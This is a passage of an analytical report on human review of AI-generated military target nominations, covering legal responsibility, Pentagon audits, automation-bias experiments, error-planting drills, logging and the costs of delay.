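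Naming a decision-maker doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for a mistaken strike. Most war crimes require intent or something close to it, and an officer who honestly believed that a lorry was a launcher lacks that state of mind. If she committed no crime, her commander isn't liable under the doctrine of command responsibility either. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of General Stanislav Galić that recklessness, but not mere negligence, can make an attack on civilians wilful. A commander who knows that one nomination in ten is wrong and forbids further checks might be reckless, though his lawyer would argue that each strike, taken alone, was 90% likely to hit a lawful target.

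Past shootdowns and strikes don't fit Elish's prediction very well either. The US military found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike, so neither the nearest human nor anyone else took the blame. Her argument is more useful as a warning about how to assign responsibility. If a commander chooses a cut-off of 60%, allows 20 seconds per review or sets a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths, as officers described in Gaza, he should be named as responsible for that decision, along with the reviewer responsible for each strike.

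Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation if it breaches the rules. A government can therefore be held to account for a badly designed review process without proof that any one officer behaved criminally. Someone must still establish that the strike was a mistake and what checks were feasible, which is difficult when the government holds the records.

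### Whether anyone learns of the mistakes

An army can correct its reviews or its software only if it finds out when they have failed. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets of responsible AI for AI projects in general, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how far the Pentagon follows them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) carried NPR's account of the audit.

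The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. However, most teams had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are.

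The tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," meaning that it isn't a binding instruction. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

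Without monitoring after deployment, an army may not notice that its software has become less precise in a new place. Specialists in civilian harm could also detect the problem by investigating who died, but Central Command had only one such specialist left when it prepared its target list for Iran.

The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could include wrong nominations that a reviewer caught. Such records, together with proper investigations of completed strikes, would let an army estimate what share of wrong nominations its reviewers catch. The committee assigned testing of these systems in realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

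## Tests of measures to improve human review

An army can change how its officers review nominations without a new treaty or directive. Researchers have tested several possible changes, but almost all of the trials involved doctors, vets or online volunteers. Military writers have mostly made proposals.

A useful measure helps reviewers tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance.

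Warning people that the software makes mistakes is easy, but may not help much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a non-military experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of sample. Warned participants misclassified 32% of those samples, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people working without the AI. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without.

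In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make the alerts in its driving software more prominent and to suspend drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. The US road safety regulator opened a new investigation within four months of the recall. A year after the recall, Kahn and colleagues wrote that it still wasn't clear how well the changes worked.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

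An officer can watch a clip and record what she thinks it shows before she sees the software's label, such as "rocket launcher", so that the label doesn't shape her first impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three methods worked about equally well, so the figures below combine them.

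| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three methods recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. They did not reduce overall accuracy, since participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without them. But participants who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an army let officers choose the interface they liked most, it could end up with one that makes them more likely to miss errors.

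Experts may benefit less from recording their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

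That drop in agreement doesn't show whether the vets had become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The closest measure of how many mistakes they caught comes from the findings on which radiologists usually agree, because it is clearer there who was right. On these, the vets rejected 59% of the AI's wrong flags when they saw them from the start and 64% when they judged first. With so few vets, that difference could easily be chance.

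The vets who judged first took about as long as the others, averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay. They may have kept pace partly because they paid little attention to the AI afterwards. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with it, although it was more accurate overall. An officer who mistakes a real launcher for a load of pipes might also stick to her first answer when the AI disagrees.

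*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found the same general effect in simulated court cases. Lay participants in Spain judged defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. The AI's wrong assessments reduced participants' accuracy more when participants saw them before making their own judgement.

An officer who makes a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation may still lack the information to judge well. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked online participants to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Everyone recorded a decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. Some had seen charts of the proposed landing and information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, while others had seen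 only the charts.

In one version of the experiment, the computer was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Participants with the extra information followed its wrong recommendations less often, but still did so in roughly 40% of cases. They also reported more effort and mental demand. The computer had always correctly indicated whether conditions were risky, which may have helped participants notice its later mistakes, but targeting software that misidentifies a lorry gives no such indication.

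### Explanations and confidence displays

A reviewer who sees only a label has no basis for questioning it. Explanations show which evidence led to the label, and confidence displays show how high a score the software assigned to it. Both could help the reviewer decide which nominations to examine more closely.

Some trials support measures to improve human review. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate, and another on estimating house prices, in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. The military evidence is an experiment in which explanations reduced Israeli personnel's aversion to the software and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

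A trial that looked separately at right and wrong advice gave a more worrying result. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. A third of the participants saw only its verdict, a third could also explore charts explaining it, and a third could question a chatbot about it. The trial did not involve military operators.

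| | Agreed with the software | Decided correctly | Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74% | 62% | 57% |
| Charts | 86% | 74% | 29% |
| Chatbot | 89% | 71% | 11% |

Explanations led people to follow the software more, which made them more accurate overall because the software was usually right. But explanations also made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. The chatbot group did barely better than the 70% accuracy someone would have achieved by always agreeing with the software. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may make it easier to accept advice without checking the underlying data.

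These participants had also answered before they saw the explanations, but that didn't protect them. The vets, who rarely changed their minds, were doing their own job, while Nguyen's participants were required to have experience of AI but not of drone security. Judging first may therefore work best for people who know the subject well enough to defend their first answer.

Telling people when the AI is unsure can also fail to help. In the experiment with meals, it did no better than giving participants an explanation alone.

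Talbert proposes that targeting software show its recommendation but hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. This should stop the score from influencing her first impression. But she would still see a label such as "rocket launcher", and the study of vets suggests that a label has a strong effect of its own. The vets' software flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Vets who saw everything from the start reported 48% of findings that scored just above 60%, but only 20% of those just below. For vets who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%. Hiding the label as well as the score would be closer to what researchers have tested.

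### A second reviewer with different sources

A second reviewer helps most when she can check different sources, because two reviewers who rely on the same sources tend to miss the same errors.

In breast cancer screening, the second reader looks at the same images as the first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers, reviewing mammograms on which an AI or another radiologist had already marked suspicious areas. Across 1,760 readings, the second readers removed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%), but also dismissed 13 of 316 correct detections.

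Second readers removed half of the AI's false alarms, which is useful, but they missed some kinds far more often than others. They corrected 63% of the false alarms over harmless large calcium deposits but only 21% of those over harmless masses. Most of the cancers in the study were masses, so a harmless mass looked much like a cancer. In targeting, if a load of pipes looks like a launcher to the first officer, the second will probably make the same mistake.

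*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, likewise notes that settling disagreements between readers can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't share it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong nominations, 60 look wrong in the footage and 40 don't. If each reviewer catches four in five of the visible errors, the first catches 48 and the second about ten more. Adding more reviewers of the same footage can't raise the total above 60. If the second reviewer instead has another source that reveals half of all errors, she will catch 26 of the 52 that the first missed, for a total of 74.

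Telling reviewers whether a person or a machine nominated a target may also help. In Sossavi's study, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. Adding the source of a nomination to a target file would take almost no time, but a former Israeli official said senior commanders in Gaza didn't receive this information.

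Talbert wants one person to find a target and another to authorise the strike, and says US practice for fast-moving targets already largely works this way. He accepts that this can strain staffing and cause delay, and suggests a short break or a secondary check for small units. Separating the two jobs lets the second person disagree but gives them no new evidence. Several people handled the list that included the school in Minab, and none of them is known to have checked any information outside the file.

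For fixed sites, an army could require a date on every piece of evidence, and a new image if the latest image is too old. This would directly address the outdated record at Minab. The date has to show when someone last looked at the site, because software can copy an old classification into a new file and give it the current date.

Lists of protected sites need the same care. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Palantir tool that searches for schools and hospitals near a target lets commanders require several searches during targeting. A search just before launch could find a clinic that opened last week, if somebody has added it to the data, but repeating the search on an unchanged list would find nothing new. No list will include a farmer's lorry, so protecting the farmer takes a second drone or a telephone call.

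### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An army can estimate what share of wrong nominations its reviewers catch by inserting some itself, even if it doesn't know which of the real nominations are wrong. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this a reliance drill, in which an investigator secretly adds mistakes to an AI's output and records whether the user notices. Companies already test employees in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

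If officers in a drill catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is:

catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of planted errors)

If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 60%, plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%. Planting 400 errors would halve the margin. If ten officers each saw ten of the 100 errors, the estimate would be fairly good for the group but poor for any one officer. An officer who caught six out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

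The drill must also include valid targets, because an officer who refuses everything will catch every planted error. The share of errors should be realistic, because officers will soon become suspicious if half the nominations are wrong. If one in 20 is wrong, planting 100 errors takes 2,000 nominations, and reviewing them takes 67 hours at two minutes each or 667 hours at 20 minutes each. A large force could do this a few times a year, but a small unit probably couldn't.

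Hunter and colleagues include a military version of their drill, in which operators compare an AI's threat analysis with other data. They insist on running it only in a dedicated training environment, because a missed error in a live operation could kill someone. The drill could last a long time, to reproduce the sustained attention the real job requires. They also warn that people may become anxious or too suspicious of good advice, and recommend a debriefing afterwards.

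It is not yet known whether drills improve performance. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students, some of whom would get one or two planted errors and immediate feedback, but they report no results. Even if drills don't improve performance, they are useful for measuring the problem, and they could also compare other ways to improve review. For example, half the officers could see labels immediately and half only after judging, with the same planted errors for both groups.

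It is harder to tell whether an officer who does well in a drill will also do well in a war. In a drill, as in the experiments, she knows that somebody may be testing her and that no real strike depends on her answer. Trainers also plant only the mistakes they can think of. Before the war with Iran, a trainer might have planted dozens of mislabelled lorries but no school that the database listed as a naval facility.

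Dratsch's study of radiologists was close to a drill of this kind, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the study's figures don't apply directly to practice. A poor result in a drill is probably more informative than a good one. Officers who miss 40% of planted errors while rested and expecting a test are unlikely to do better at the end of a long night, but officers who catch 95% in the drill might do much worse.

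### Logs, caps and audits

Software can record how long an officer had each file open, what she looked at and whether she refused the nomination. This adds no review time and can expose checks that were too short to be real. For example, an officer who had a file open for four seconds can't have watched the three-minute clip in it.

Longer times are harder to interpret. The two groups of vets took about the same time, but the AI influenced them to different degrees, so a log of review times would not have shown the difference. An officer can also leave a file open without reviewing it.

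A low refusal rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose two units each log 30 refusals in 1,000 nominations, a rate of 3%. In one unit, only those 30 nominations were wrong, and the reviewers found them all. In the other, 300 were wrong, and the reviewers missed 270.

Agudo and colleagues cite a real case from Catalonia, where officials use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Their screens don't show the software's track record. These figures are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than they look, because the 3.2% seems to cover all assessments, including low-risk ones that may usually have been right. A commander who saw such a figure and demanded more refusals might get random ones.

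Talbert would require the person approving a strike to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria now. This would give an auditor something to check, and "tubes on a launch rail, seen from two angles" is a better reason than "system rated it 0.83". He also wants software to make questioning a target as easy as approving it, which fits the data-labelling experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Talbert admits that people under pressure may write the sentence by rote, and that no interface will preserve judgement if the institution punishes hesitation.

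A cap on nominations per reviewer would limit workload. With a cap of 24 per eight-hour shift, each nomination could get 20 minutes. Checking 1,000 nominations in a day would then take 42 reviewers, so a commander with ten would have to find more staff or accept 240 reviews a day. No army appears to have published a trial of such a cap. It would prevent a commander from getting more approvals by telling the same reviewers to hurry, but it wouldn't give reviewers better evidence.

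Audits could show whether the reviews worked if investigators examined random samples of both approvals and refusals. Suppose officers approve 900 nominations and refuse 100, and the samples suggest that 10% of the approvals and 60% of the refusals were wrong nominations. The officers then let through about 90 wrong nominations and stopped about 60, so they caught about 40% of the 150 total.

Audits require investigators with access to the sites, witnesses and intelligence, but Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team to one specialist before the war with Iran. They also come too late to protect the people in the sample, though they can show commanders which kinds of target to stop approving on similar evidence.

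### When delay costs lives

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blamed the delay on rules that required certainty of no collateral damage for some targets.

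His objection is serious, but it applies to some checks much more than others. Recording a first impression takes seconds and a dated image takes minutes, both far less time than a 45-day approval.

Even a ten-minute check can lead to more deaths than it prevents. In a hypothetical list of 100 nominated launchers, 20 are really farmers' lorries with one person in each. A check that catches half the errors saves ten people. But if 5% of the 80 real launchers fire during the delay and each salvo kills three people, 12 die. The same delay would cause no deaths if the targets were 100 ammunition stores that nobody was about to use.

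Waiting can also give an attacker better options. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan in 2010 when an army convoy came under fire from a town. He believed bombing the firing positions would have been lawful, but he and his wingman held back because of the civilians nearby. The fire didn't seem to be killing anyone in the convoy, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the positions. Waiting would have been much harder to defend if soldiers had been dying.

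Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence or against drone swarms, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, but wants to keep them for planned and strategic strikes. This division is reasonable, but the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was doing missile defence. The crew had no time for a second reviewer, so the useful checks had to come earlier, when the army equipped and trained it.
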